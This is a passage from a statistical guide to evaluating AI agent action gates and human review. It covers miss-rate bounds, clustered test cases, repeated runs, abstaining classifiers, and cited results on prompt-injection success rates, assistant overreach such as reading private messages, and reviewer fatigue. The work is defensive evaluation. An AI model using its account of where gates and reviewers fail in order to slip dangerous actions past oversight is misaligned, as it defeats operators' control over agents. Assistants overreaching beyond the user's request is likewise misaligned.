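Looking at results during a test has a similar effect to adding categories. A team that needs a 5% bound might test 59 cases and stop if there are no misses. Otherwise it continues to 93 cases and accepts one miss, then to 124 with two, 153 with three and 181 with four. Each step is a valid plan by itself. But a gate whose true miss rate is 5% passes at one of the five steps about 12% of the time, because each step adds another chance to pass by luck.

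The team can avoid this by choosing one sample size in advance and reporting the result at that size. If it wants several looks, it can divide the 5% among them. With five looks at 1% each, stopping at the first one requires 90 clean cases instead of 59. The team can always stop once the gate has failed, because stopping then can't approve a bad gate. In the plan with 181 cases, for example, it can stop at the fifth miss.

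If the team writes down the categories, limits, sample sizes and stopping rule before the test, readers can easily check whether it kept to its plan.

### Can any test certify very rare misses?

The table of sample sizes implies that showing a miss rate is small requires a very large test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) makes this point more generally about what safety tests for language models can establish. It covers tests that send a model harmful prompts and count harmful answers. The equivalent test for a gate sends it dangerous actions and counts misses.

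Kaur's first measure, false certification, is the chance that an unsafe system gets a perfect result. At a true harm rate of one in 1,000, this chance is (1 − 0.001)^n for n independent tests.

| Test | Prompts | Chance of a perfect result at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59.4% |
| Largest of the eight suites reviewed | 2,100 | 12.2% |

At a harm rate of one in 1,000, a suite needs about 2,995 prompts to reduce the chance of observing no harm to below 5%. At a rate of one in 100, it needs 299, and seven of the eight suites are large enough.

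The 73.1% is the probability that a system with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would give no harmful answers in 313 prompts, not the probability that a system with that result is unsafe. It is consistent with the upper bound, because no harmful answers in 313 prompts supports a bound of 0.95%, nearly ten times that harm rate. Reporting the bound therefore does not certify that a system's harm rate is one in 1,000 or lower.

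The second measure is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the result. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate p with an acceptable rate half as large. A perfect result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

If 520 prompts produce no failures and p is one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would then lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to 44%. If p is one in 100, the same result would lower it to 7%. A test with no failures is therefore much weaker evidence against a rare failure than against a common one.

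One harmful answer in 520 can be evidence for or against an elevated rate of harmful answers, depending on the rates being compared. If the elevated rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, the result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54. If the elevated rate is one in 100 and the acceptable rate is again half, the result favours the acceptable rate, because the elevated rate predicts about five harmful answers and the acceptable rate between two and three.

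The required ratio depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a perfect result has to reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a rate of one in 100, 9,204 at one in 1,000 and 92,097 at one in 10,000.

Kaur then limits a test to 100,000 independent trials. With that many trials, a perfect result can't halve the odds that the rate is elevated if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, but does not claim that any particular category of harm is this rare.

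The conclusion follows from its assumptions, and changing some of them makes little difference. If the acceptable rate is zero instead of half the elevated one, the boundary moves to about one in 144,000. If the evaluator wants to reduce the odds tenfold instead of halving them, it moves to about one in 22,000. Correlated cases make a clean result more likely by chance, which strengthens the conclusion. Raising the chosen ceiling of 100,000 cases to a million moves the boundary by a factor of ten. Running a million commands through a classifier may be practical, but writing and labelling a million independent ones is much harder.

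A more important assumption is that each trial fails at the rare rate in question. An evaluator can often avoid this by testing the gate only on dangerous actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the gate misses 1% of those, or one action in 100,000 overall. To support that figure with randomly chosen actions, the evaluator would need about 300,000 of them without a miss. Testing 299 dangerous actions without a miss supports a 1% bound on the miss rate, and multiplying by the prevalence gives the same one in 100,000.

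This test saves work only if the dangerous actions come from somewhere other than ordinary traffic, such as staged tasks. Finding 299 of them in ordinary traffic would mean labelling about 299,000 actions, which saves almost no work. If the cases do come from elsewhere, the evaluator has to assume that they resemble the dangerous actions in real use. The evaluator also has to know how common dangerous actions are. The method doesn't help if the miss rate itself must be as low as one in 100,000, as an operator might want for commands that could destroy every backup.

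Kaur's analysis allows another way around the boundary, which is to make each trial more informative. If a skilled red team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, one campaign that fails to break the system reduces the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine, and two reduce them by a factor of 81. These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to measure. To estimate the first, the evaluator could give the team a gate with a known weakness and see how often they find it. Estimating the second requires a gate already known to be acceptable. A campaign of a hundred attempts, each building on the last, counts as only one trial.

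The claim applies to tests that record only pass or fail. If a gate gives each action a danger score, an evaluator can see how close each dangerous action came to being allowed. Scores far above the threshold in all 299 cases are more reassuring than scores just above it. But inferring a miss rate of one in 100,000 from those scores requires an assumption about their distribution far beyond the tested cases, and the test can't check that assumption.

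## Counting independent cases: templates, repeated runs and paired comparisons

The binomial bound on a miss rate assumes that the test cases are independent. Cases from one template usually aren't, because a classifier tends to catch or miss them together. For example, if it misses the danger in deleting one storage bucket, it will probably also miss it when the bucket has another name.

Suppose a test has 600 dangerous cases, 20 from each of 30 templates, and the classifier catches them all. With n = 600, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.5%. But suppose the classifier misses every case from 5% of the templates that people might write, and catches everything else. Its true miss rate is then 5%, ten times the bound, but 30 randomly chosen templates would still include none of the templates it misses 21% of the time.

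### Design effect and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike the results from the same template are. If each miss is scored as 1 and each catch as 0, r is the share of the total variance that lies between templates. When r is 0, two results from the same template are no more alike than two from different templates. When r is 1, the classifier misses either all of a template's cases or none.

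With m cases per template (m is not the miss rate here), correlation multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·r

effective sample size = number of cases / design effect

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the actual sample. Using it in place of n gives an approximate bound for the 600 clean cases.

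| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 207 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 57 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 9.5% |

At r = 0.5, doubling the test to 40 cases per template raises the effective size only from 57 to 59. Spreading the original 600 cases over 60 templates raises it from 57 to 109.

The bound is approximate because r alone doesn't determine how likely a test with no misses is. If the classifier misses about half the cases in one template out of ten and none elsewhere, r is about 0.5 and the exact bound is 5.0%. If miss rates follow a beta distribution across templates, the same r gives a bound of 2.8%. The approximate bound of 5.1% is therefore close to the worst case for that r.

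Templates of unequal size raise the bound further, because m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared template sizes divided by the total number of cases. If 10 of the 30 templates had 50 cases each and the other 20 had 5 each, m would be 42.5 instead of 20, and the bound at r = 0.5 would double to about 10%.

The design effect can also fall below 1. It was between 0.28 and 0.88 for some results in *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), a study of medical AI agents and protected patient records. All 100 patients went through the full set of test conditions, so their results differed less than independent draws would have. But the confidence intervals for those results apply only to new patients under the same conditions. An evaluator who fills every template with the same mix of easy and hard cases could see a similar effect, but the result would be no more certain for a new kind of case.

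### When the test has no misses

A clean test can't be used to estimate r, because the verdicts don't vary and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The evaluator can borrow a value from a similar test that had misses, such as a test of an earlier version of the gate. But the new version may fail in a different pattern, so a report that borrows r should also give the bound for r = 1.

The conservative alternative is to count templates instead of cases. A template fails if the classifier misses any of its cases, and the binomial formula then applies to the number of failed templates. With no failures in 30 templates, the upper bound is 9.5%, the same as for r = 1. This method requires no assumption about correlation within templates, but the templates must be independent of each other.

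This bound is for the share of templates in which the classifier would miss at least one of 20 cases. It is also a valid bound on the ordinary miss rate if all templates count equally, because the share of cases missed cannot exceed the share of templates with a miss. But it can be far too high. If the classifier misses one case in each of three templates, it has missed 0.5% of the cases but failed 10% of the templates, and the upper bound is about 24%.

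The share of failed templates also depends on how many cases each template has, so a report should state that number. A classifier that misses 1% of cases at random will fail 18% of templates with 20 cases and 39% of templates with 50. An evaluator can avoid this problem when bounding the ordinary miss rate by picking one case per template at random before the test and calculating the bound from those 30 cases alone. This leaves most of the data unused, but a few scattered misses are unlikely to affect the bound.

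### Resampling whole templates

If there are enough misses, a cluster bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty without a value for r. The evaluator draws templates at random with replacement, keeps all the cases from each one drawn, and recalculates the miss rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, used this method on a guardrail that flags an email agent's replies when they closely resemble text the agent has retrieved. The guardrail wrongly flagged 70 of 192 harmless replies (36%), which came from 24 templates with eight replies each. Resampling the templates gave an interval of 22% to 52%, more than twice as wide as the interval of about 30% to 44% that treating the replies as independent would give. The difference implies a design effect of nearly 5 and a correlation of about 0.55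 between replies from the same template. Much of that correlation comes from the type of request, because the guardrail flagged most replies that quoted or reused a text and no ordinary acknowledgments.

The guardrail caught 11 of the 19 replies that passed on an injected instruction. These replies came from at most 12 attack framings, so several must have shared one. The interval for recall, accounting for this clustering, was 35% to 77%. That is about the same as for 19 independent cases, so the shared framings seem to have added little uncertainty.

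The unit to resample is the largest group whose cases are likely to succeed or fail for a shared reason. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of defences against AI-written social engineering, resamples 20 families of scenarios and keeps all the variants of each together. It warns that the resulting intervals describe variation among the scenarios constructed for the study and are not guarantees for deployment. For cases from real logs, the group may be a work session. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the company behind the coding tool Cursor tested its action gate partly on 6,122 labelled actions. The team had removed duplicates of common actions, but all the labelled actions came from about 12 hours of developer sessions, so many must share a user, a project and a task.

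A cluster bootstrap needs individual judgments, but sometimes only the totals are available. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports rates for 670 model outputs from 52 prompts without the individual judgments, so it calculates a Wilson interval as if there were only 52 cases. Readers can do the same for a published miss rate if the report gives the number of templates.

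The cluster bootstrap works badly when misses are rare, so the template count is safer for a good gate. Like the basic bootstrap, it gives an upper bound of zero if the test has no misses, and *The Price of Thinking* (2026) doesn't treat such a result as informative. The cluster bootstrap is still unreliable with a few misses. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, simulated tests with 110 cases from 56 programming problems. At a true rate of 3%, the 95% interval contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, partly because roughly 8% of such tests would have no positive cases.

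### Repeated runs of the same case

Language models can give different verdicts on the same input, so evaluators often run each case several times. These runs form a group, just as cases from one template do. In the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode, each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios ran ten times and no attack succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.4%. If only the scenarios are independent, it is 4.1%. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same scenario, it would be about 2.3%. The three Claude models in the test faced the same scenarios, so pooling their results doesn't add any new scenarios.

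The number of affected scenarios also matters when some attacks succeed. In the same evaluation, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 5.83%, or 42 of 720 attempts, against an OpenAI model in Codex's automatic review mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many scenarios those 42 successes came from, and the number could be anywhere from five to 42. The share of scenarios with at least one successful attack could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 58%.

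Repeated verdicts on the same item are often strongly correlated. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference. On the part of their data where half the answers were correct, the correlation between repeated verdicts, r, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts on an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More runs cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is two at r = 0.5. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found similar correlations, from 0.59 to 0.95, on a code benchmark.

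A consistent gate has a high intraclass correlation (r). This isn't a defect, but the same consistency means that further runs add little information about the gate. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend publishing r alongside accuracy because it separates differences in task difficulty from an agent's inconsistency.

Some gates are much less consistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's gate three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. At least six verdicts must have changed between the last two runs. An evaluator who ran the test only once would have reported a miss rate of 54%, 42% or 67%, depending on the run.

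The results of Jing and colleagues varied even more. They asked one small model for a direct verdict on 80 forbidden requests, in three runs with different random seeds, and it allowed 3, 0 and 14 of them. An evaluator who saw only the second run would have calculated an upper bound of 3.7% on the miss rate, or 7.2% if only the 40 underlying scenarios counted as independent. The miss rate in the third run was 17.5%. The number of lawful requests the model allowed rose and fell with the number of forbidden ones (57, 41 and 71 of 80), so the model was more permissive overall in some runs than in others. One possible cause is that every request in a run used the same seed. Since each answer was only a few word pieces long, the same random number may have changed many verdicts at once. Using a different seed for each request would prevent this, and repeating the whole test would help to detect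 it.

Repeated runs also help find faults in a gate. Gomes and McPeak describe looking for "flapping", where the gate allows the same case six times and blocks it four. They found this usually meant the policy or prompt was underspecified, and they used such cases to tighten it.

How to score an unstable case depends on how the gate is used. If it gives one verdict per action, a dangerous case that it allows in four runs out of ten counts as 0.4 of a miss. Counting the case as caught because at least one run blocked it would make the gate look much better than it is. In Dong's main test, a single reading by an AI code reviewer flagged 10.7% of defective programs, while at least one of eight readings flagged 30.0%. If an agent can resubmit a blocked action, the single-run miss rate understates the risk. When the gate allows a dangerous action 10% of the time and the agent tries it up to three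 times, the action gets through about 27% of the time, provided the verdicts are independent. For such an agent, it is more realistic to count a case as missed if any of several runs allows it.

### Comparing two gates on the same cases

To compare two gates, an evaluator should run both on the same cases. Most cases will be easy for both gates or hard for both, and only the cases where the gates disagree show which is better. The exact McNemar test uses only those.

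Jing and colleagues compared two ways of asking one model for a verdict. In "direct review" the model gave only a decision, while in "schema review" it also had to list its reasons in a fixed format. The table shows the results on 80 lawful requests, so every block is a false block.

| | Schema review allows | Schema review blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct review allows | 58 | 2 |
| Direct review blocks | 13 | 7 |

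Direct review blocked 20 lawful requests and schema review blocked 9. They disagreed on 15 requests, and schema review was right on 13 of them. If the two methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 15 + 105) / 2¹⁵ = 0.0074

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1 or 2 heads in 15 tosses. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 20 of 80 with 9 of 80 would give a probability of about 0.04, so pairing makes the evidence much stronger.

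The same calculation works for misses, but good gates produce few disagreements. Direct review allowed 5 of the 80 forbidden requests and schema review allowed none. With a 5 to 0 split, the probability is 2/32, or 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Getting below that threshold takes at least six disagreements, even when they all favour the same gate. If two gates disagree on 3% of dangerous cases, it takes about 200 such cases to find six disagreements.

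The McNemar test treats the cases as independent, but each scenario in this comparison contributed two lawful requests. Jing and colleagues therefore also ran a sign-flip test on whole scenarios. Schema review did better in nine scenarios and worse in one, with no net change in the other 30. They calculated the result for every possible combination of swapping or keeping the two methods' verdicts in the ten scenarios with a net change. Of the 1,024 combinations, 16 gave a difference at least as large as the real one, for a p-value of 0.016. This is weaker evidence than the earlier 0.0074, but still fairly strong.

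However, the advantage was not stable across runs. When they repeated the comparison with three random seeds and a setting that made the model's answers more variable, schema review allowed 12 more lawful requests than direct review in one run, 27 more in another and 3 fewer in the last. Only the gain of 27 remained significant after they corrected for all 36 comparisons in the repeated study. The McNemar test accounts for verdicts that change randomly and independently, but not for a shift that affects a whole run.

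An interval for the size of the difference is also useful. Jing and colleagues resampled whole scenarios, keeping both methods' verdicts together, and found that schema review allowed 13.75 percentage points more of the lawful requests, with an interval of 5 to 24 points. Such intervals need checking by simulation. Dong tried two other ways of constructing intervals for paired differences but used neither. They contained the true difference only 42% and 8% of the time instead of 95%.

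Anthropic's August experiment also produced paired data, because auto mode judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the human testers. Auto mode alone blocked 800 of them, and the testers alone blocked 6. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the commands were distinct. Even if the disagreements involved only ten distinct commands, with auto mode ahead on each, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be 0.002. We can therefore be confident that auto mode caught more, but less certain of its exact miss rate. If there were 50 distinct commands, with a correlation of 0.5 between repeats of the same command, the effective sample size would be about 95, and the upper bound on auto mode's miss rate would rise from 12.7% to about 18%.

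## Measuring a gate that can abstain

A gate can look good by referring every action to a person, because it then never allows a dangerous one itself. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often the gate abstains and what happens to the actions it refers.

Researchers call a classifier that can abstain a selective classifier. It combines an ordinary classifier with a rule for when to use its answer. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) uses a common rule, abstaining when the score falls between two thresholds. An action gate with this rule allows actions that score below the lower threshold and blocks those that score above the upper one.

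Coverage is the share of actions that the gate decides itself, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If a gate decides 900 of 1,000 actions and gets 9 of them wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 1%.

### When abstaining costs less than deciding

Chow's rule determines when a classifier should abstain. In *ECUASₙ*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 1957 paper on character recognition, in which Chow assigned a penalty to each kind of error and another to giving no answer.

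Let q be the probability that an action is dangerous, given everything the gate knows about it. As before, C_M is the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false block. C_A is the cost of asking a person, who for now always gives the right answer. The three verdicts then have these expected costs:

- Allow: q·C_M
- Block: (1 − q)·C_F
- Abstain: C_A

Abstaining is cheapest when C_A is below both of the others, which happens when

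C_A / C_M < q < 1 − C_A / C_F

Suppose a miss wastes 500 minutes of work, a false block wastes 5 minutes and a question takes 1 minute. The gate should allow actions with less than a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, block those with more than an 80% chance and ask about the rest. If it couldn't ask, it should block any action with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous and allow the rest.

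If a false block wastes only half a minute, the gate should never ask, because blocking always loses less time than asking a one-minute question. In Claude Code's auto mode, a wrong block usually means only a retry, which may be part of why its classifier never asks.

Unequal costs also change which actions most need a review. Many systems abstain when the probability of the likelier label is low. By that measure, an action with a 60% chance of being dangerous is much more uncertain than one with a 5% chance. But the best verdict for both is to block, at an expected cost of 2 minutes for the first and 4.75 minutes for the second, so a review saves more on the second. Estienne and colleagues warn that a gate can make poor decisions if its measure of uncertainty doesn't match the costs its user cares about.

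An operator who can't assign a loss to asking a question can set a limit instead. They can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix a minimum coverage, perhaps because only two people are available to answer questions, and minimize the selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the solutions to both problems differ from Chow's only in the threshold. The classifier picks the verdict with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is above the threshold.

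### The standard risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as a classifier answers more cases. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator sorts the test cases by the classifier's confidence, keeps only the one with the highest confidence and calculates the error rate. The evaluator then adds the next case and recalculates, repeating this until the classifier answers every case.

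Suppose a classifier answers ten cases, and its fourth and ninth most confident answers are wrong. Its selective risk is zero up to 30% coverage, 25% at 40% coverage and 20% at full coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, which is 13% here.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. An error near the top of the list counts at almost every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is a large share of the few cases answered. If the classifier got its first case wrong instead of its fourth, the error would add 29 percentage points to AURC rather than 11.

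*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight. In a large sample, an error with higher confidence than a share G of all cases has weight −ln(1 − G). An error of median confidence has a weight of 0.7, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the errors among answered cases by the total number of cases instead of the number answered. In the example, generalized risk is 10% at a coverage of 40%, because the classifier answered four of the ten cases and got one wrong. The AUGRC is the average of generalized risk over all levels of coverage, which is 9% here. Moving the error from fourth place to first raises its contribution only from 7 to 10 percentage points. The AUGRC is easier to interpret because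 it is the average share of all cases that end in an undetected error.

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison, the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of its errors scored better on AURC, because the other method made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A handful of labelling mistakes can therefore change which gate looks best under AURC.

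Both areas depend only on the order of the confidence scores, but Chow's rule requires actual probabilities. Estienne and colleagues therefore propose a family of metrics that average the expected loss over a range of penalties for abstaining. A classifier does well on these metrics only if its stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. Where accepting a wrong answer could do severe harm, the researchers recommend the version that penalizes confident errors most.

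Evaluators should also be careful when combining curves from separately trained classifiers. According to the Pap smear study, pooling results from five versions of a classifier mixes confidence scores on different scales, so the pooled AURC can differ a lot from the average of the five. The same problem arises when an evaluator tests on each template in turn, trains a new classifier for each, and pools the results.

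### Why the standard curve fails for rare dangers

Selective risk at full coverage is one minus accuracy, so, like accuracy, it can look good when dangers are rare even if the gate misses all of them. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, a gate that allows everything has a selective risk of only 0.1% at full coverage. If its confidence scores are random, it also gets excellent values for AURC (0.1%) and AUGRC (0.05%).

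Pugnana and Ruggieri replace the error rate with the area under the ROC curve, measured on the cases where the classifier doesn't abstain. This metric is useful when the aim is to rank cases, as in credit scoring, but an operator can't use it to work out how many dangerous actions will run.

### A curve for dangerous actions

A more useful curve plots the miss rate before any review against the escalation rate. A gate escalates an action by abstaining and passing it to a person, and the escalation rate here is the share of harmless actions it escalates. When dangerous actions are rare, this rate is almost equal to one minus coverage. The false-block rate has to appear beside the curve, because a gate can avoid escalating by blocking instead.

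The following invented test has 100 dangerous and 1,000 harmless actions, each with a danger score from 0 to 100.

| Danger score | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 65 | 4 |
| 50–89 | 15 | 16 |
| 20–49 | 10 | 50 |
| 5–19 | 5 | 130 |
| 1–4 | 2 | 300 |
| 0 | 3 | 500 |

Suppose the gate blocks every action that scores 90 or more. The evaluator lowers the score at which the gate starts to ask and repeats the counts at each step. Each row of the next table is one point on the curve.

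| Gate asks from a score of | Miss rate before review | Dangerous actions escalated | Harmless actions escalated | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 20% | 15% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 10% | 25% | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 5% | 30% | 19.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 3% | 32% | 49.6% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 35% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The first questions reduce the miss rate most. Asking about 1.6% of harmless actions lowers it by 15 percentage points, while raising that share from 6.6% to 19.6% lowers it by only 5. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, about one in 2,600 (0.04%) of the actions scoring from 5 to 19 is dangerous. That is well below the 0.2% at which asking becomes worthwhile with the costs above.

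Selective risk would make this gate look worse when it abstains. At the same prevalence, selective risk rises from 0.43% when the gate never abstains to 0.50% when it starts abstaining at a score of 5, even though the miss rate falls from 35% to 5%. The number of false blocks stays the same while the gate makes fewer decisions, so false blocks become a larger share of its decisions.

Each point on the curve needs its own confidence bound. With 5 misses in 100 dangerous actions, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 10%. If the evaluator picks the best point after seeing the curve, that bound is too low. The next section covers how to choose a threshold properly.

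Some medical studies already use a curve for the dangerous class, but the denominator needs checking. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease and can refer images to a doctor. The paper's critical false-negative rate is the share of serious cases graded as safe, excluding those the model referred. In the invented example, a gate that starts asking at a score of 5 allows 5 dangerous actions and blocks 65, so the rate is 5 in 70, or 7.1%. If the gate then escalated 20 of the dangerous actions it now blocks, the rate would rise to 10%, although no more dangerous actions had run. Dividing by all dangerous actions gives 5% in both cases.

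Toure and Stephens also found that basing referrals on uncertainty about serious grades lowered their summary measure of risk by 34.7% compared with using a standard measure of overall uncertainty. Only uncertainty between a harmless grade and a serious one calls for a referral, but the overall measure also counts uncertainty between two harmless grades. A gate that sorts actions into several kinds of harm could use the same approach.

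Evaluators can also report the standard areas under risk-coverage curves, AURC and AUGRC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) gives both, along with the share of images sent to a radiologist and the rate at which malignant nodules were not sent for a biopsy.

### The ParseGap comparison

*ParseGap* (Li, November 2026) reports both kinds of rate for the command checkers of eight coding agents and for ShellPlan, a new checker that Li built. In one part of the test, the policy allowed only commands that read information. The test set had 161 commands that only read and 316 that do more. A "wrongly allowed" command is therefore one that falls outside this policy, and many of the 316 would do no serious harm.

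The table shows the three checkers with the fewest wrongly allowed commands, and Roo Code, which escalated much less. The upper bounds are one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds and the intervals are Wilson intervals, all at 95% confidence.

| Checker | Wrongly allowed | Upper bound | Read-only commands escalated | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellPlan | 0 of 316 | 0.9% | 12 of 161 (7.5%) | 4.3–12.6% |
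| Mistral Vibe | 2 of 316 | 2.0% | 28 of 161 (17.4%) | 12.3–24.0% |
| Codex | 2 of 316 | 2.0% | 37 of 161 (23.0%) | 17.2–30.1% |
| Roo Code | 12 of 316 | 6.1% | 4 of 161 (2.5%) | 1.0–6.2% |

These checkers follow written rules and don't give scores, so each one is a single point on the plot, not a curve. ShellPlan is better than Mistral Vibe and Codex on both measures. Neither ShellPlan nor Roo Code is better than the other on both, so the choice between them depends on how harmful each type of error is.

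The difference between 0 and 2 wrongly allowed commands is very weak evidence that one checker is better than the other. All the checkers judged the same commands, so ShellPlan and Mistral Vibe disagreed on two of the 316. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either checker, both would favor the same one with probability 0.5.

The evidence on escalations is stronger. We can be fairly confident that ShellPlan escalates fewer commands of this kind than Mistral Vibe. Li gives only totals, so we don't know how many commands both checkers escalated, but even if they had none in common, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 by chance is only 0.017. We can't tell from the totals whether Mistral Vibe or Codex escalates fewer, because the corresponding probability ranges from 0.004 to 0.32 depending on the overlap.

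All these calculations treat the commands as independent, although many of the commands use the same few programs. They also can't correct for Li having designed both the test and the winning checker.

In Li's test on recorded agent sessions, ShellPlan escalated far more often than an operator relying on the 7.5% figure would have expected. In 48 sessions from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, it allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps and escalated the other 25%. Codex allowed 73% of them, so its disadvantage relative to ShellPlan almost disappeared. In 12 sessions from another agent, OpenHands, ShellPlan escalated all 108 read-only steps because that agent starts every command by changing the working folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Two missing features caused about 90% of the escalations across both sets, so a later version could have a much lower rate.

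In the same sessions, ShellPlan allowed 348 steps. Only five broke the policy, all by refreshing an internal Git file. This result is a false omission rate, so it can't be compared with the 0 of 316, which is a miss rate.

Li also measured how escalations affect an agent's work when nobody is available to answer them. In a test with ten models, each escalated command failed and the agent had to find another way. Six leading models still completed all 36 of their standard development tasks. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 33 without a gate. How much an abstention disrupts the work therefore depends on the agent as well as on the reviewer.

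### What the reviewer does with escalated actions

The curve stops at the moment when the gate asks. Let a be the share of dangerous actions that the gate allows, e the share it escalates and h the share of escalated dangerous actions that the reviewer approves. If every action reaches the gate's classifier, then

end-to-end miss rate = a + e·h

In the invented example, a gate that starts escalating actions to a reviewer at a score of 5 allows 5% of dangerous actions and escalates 30%. If the reviewer catches every dangerous action, the end-to-end miss rate is 5%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, the miss rate is 5% + 30% × 86.4%, or about 31%. Allowing the escalated actions without review would make it 35%, so the review lowers the miss rate by only about 4 percentage points.

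The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, described earlier, in which testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Over a session, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, while auto mode's block rate did not change. This fatigue would raise the example's end-to-end miss rate from about 30% to 33.5%. A gate that escalates too often can therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the dangerous commands it sends them.

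The experiment's limits could bias the figure in either direction. The testers worked in a prepared environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, although not for what. They also judged every kind of dangerous command, while a reviewer behind a gate sees only the commands the gate abstained on, which may be harder for people to judge too.

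Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for sampling error to explain, but an independent replication with developers working on their own code would be more convincing.

In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans, though they may just disagree with plans more often. Still, people may consider one clear request to approve a whole task more carefully than separate requests to approve fifty commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

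Anthropic also reports figures from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that reviewers were more careful but still unreliable. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved every action by hand, and another saw only the actions a model escalated. A third group wrote rules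 for four kinds of action, then answered the prompts those rules produced.

| How prompts arose | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | End-to-end miss rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 96 of 238 (40%) | 17% |
| Escalated by a model | 142 of 308 (46%) | 19% |
| The user's own rules | 133 of 199 (67%) | 25% |
| Anthropic's testers, for comparison | 910 of 1,053 (86%) | 31% |

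The last column applies each approval rate to the invented gate that allows 5% of dangerous actions and escalates 30%.

The second group shows that the gate's own miss rate can be misleading. The model escalated all seven overreaching actions, so its miss rate was zero. It escalated only 3 of the 11 legitimate ones. People then approved 46% of the escalated actions, even though 7 of their 10 prompts were about overreaching actions. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the reviewer in the invented example would see about 650 escalated actions for each dangerous one.

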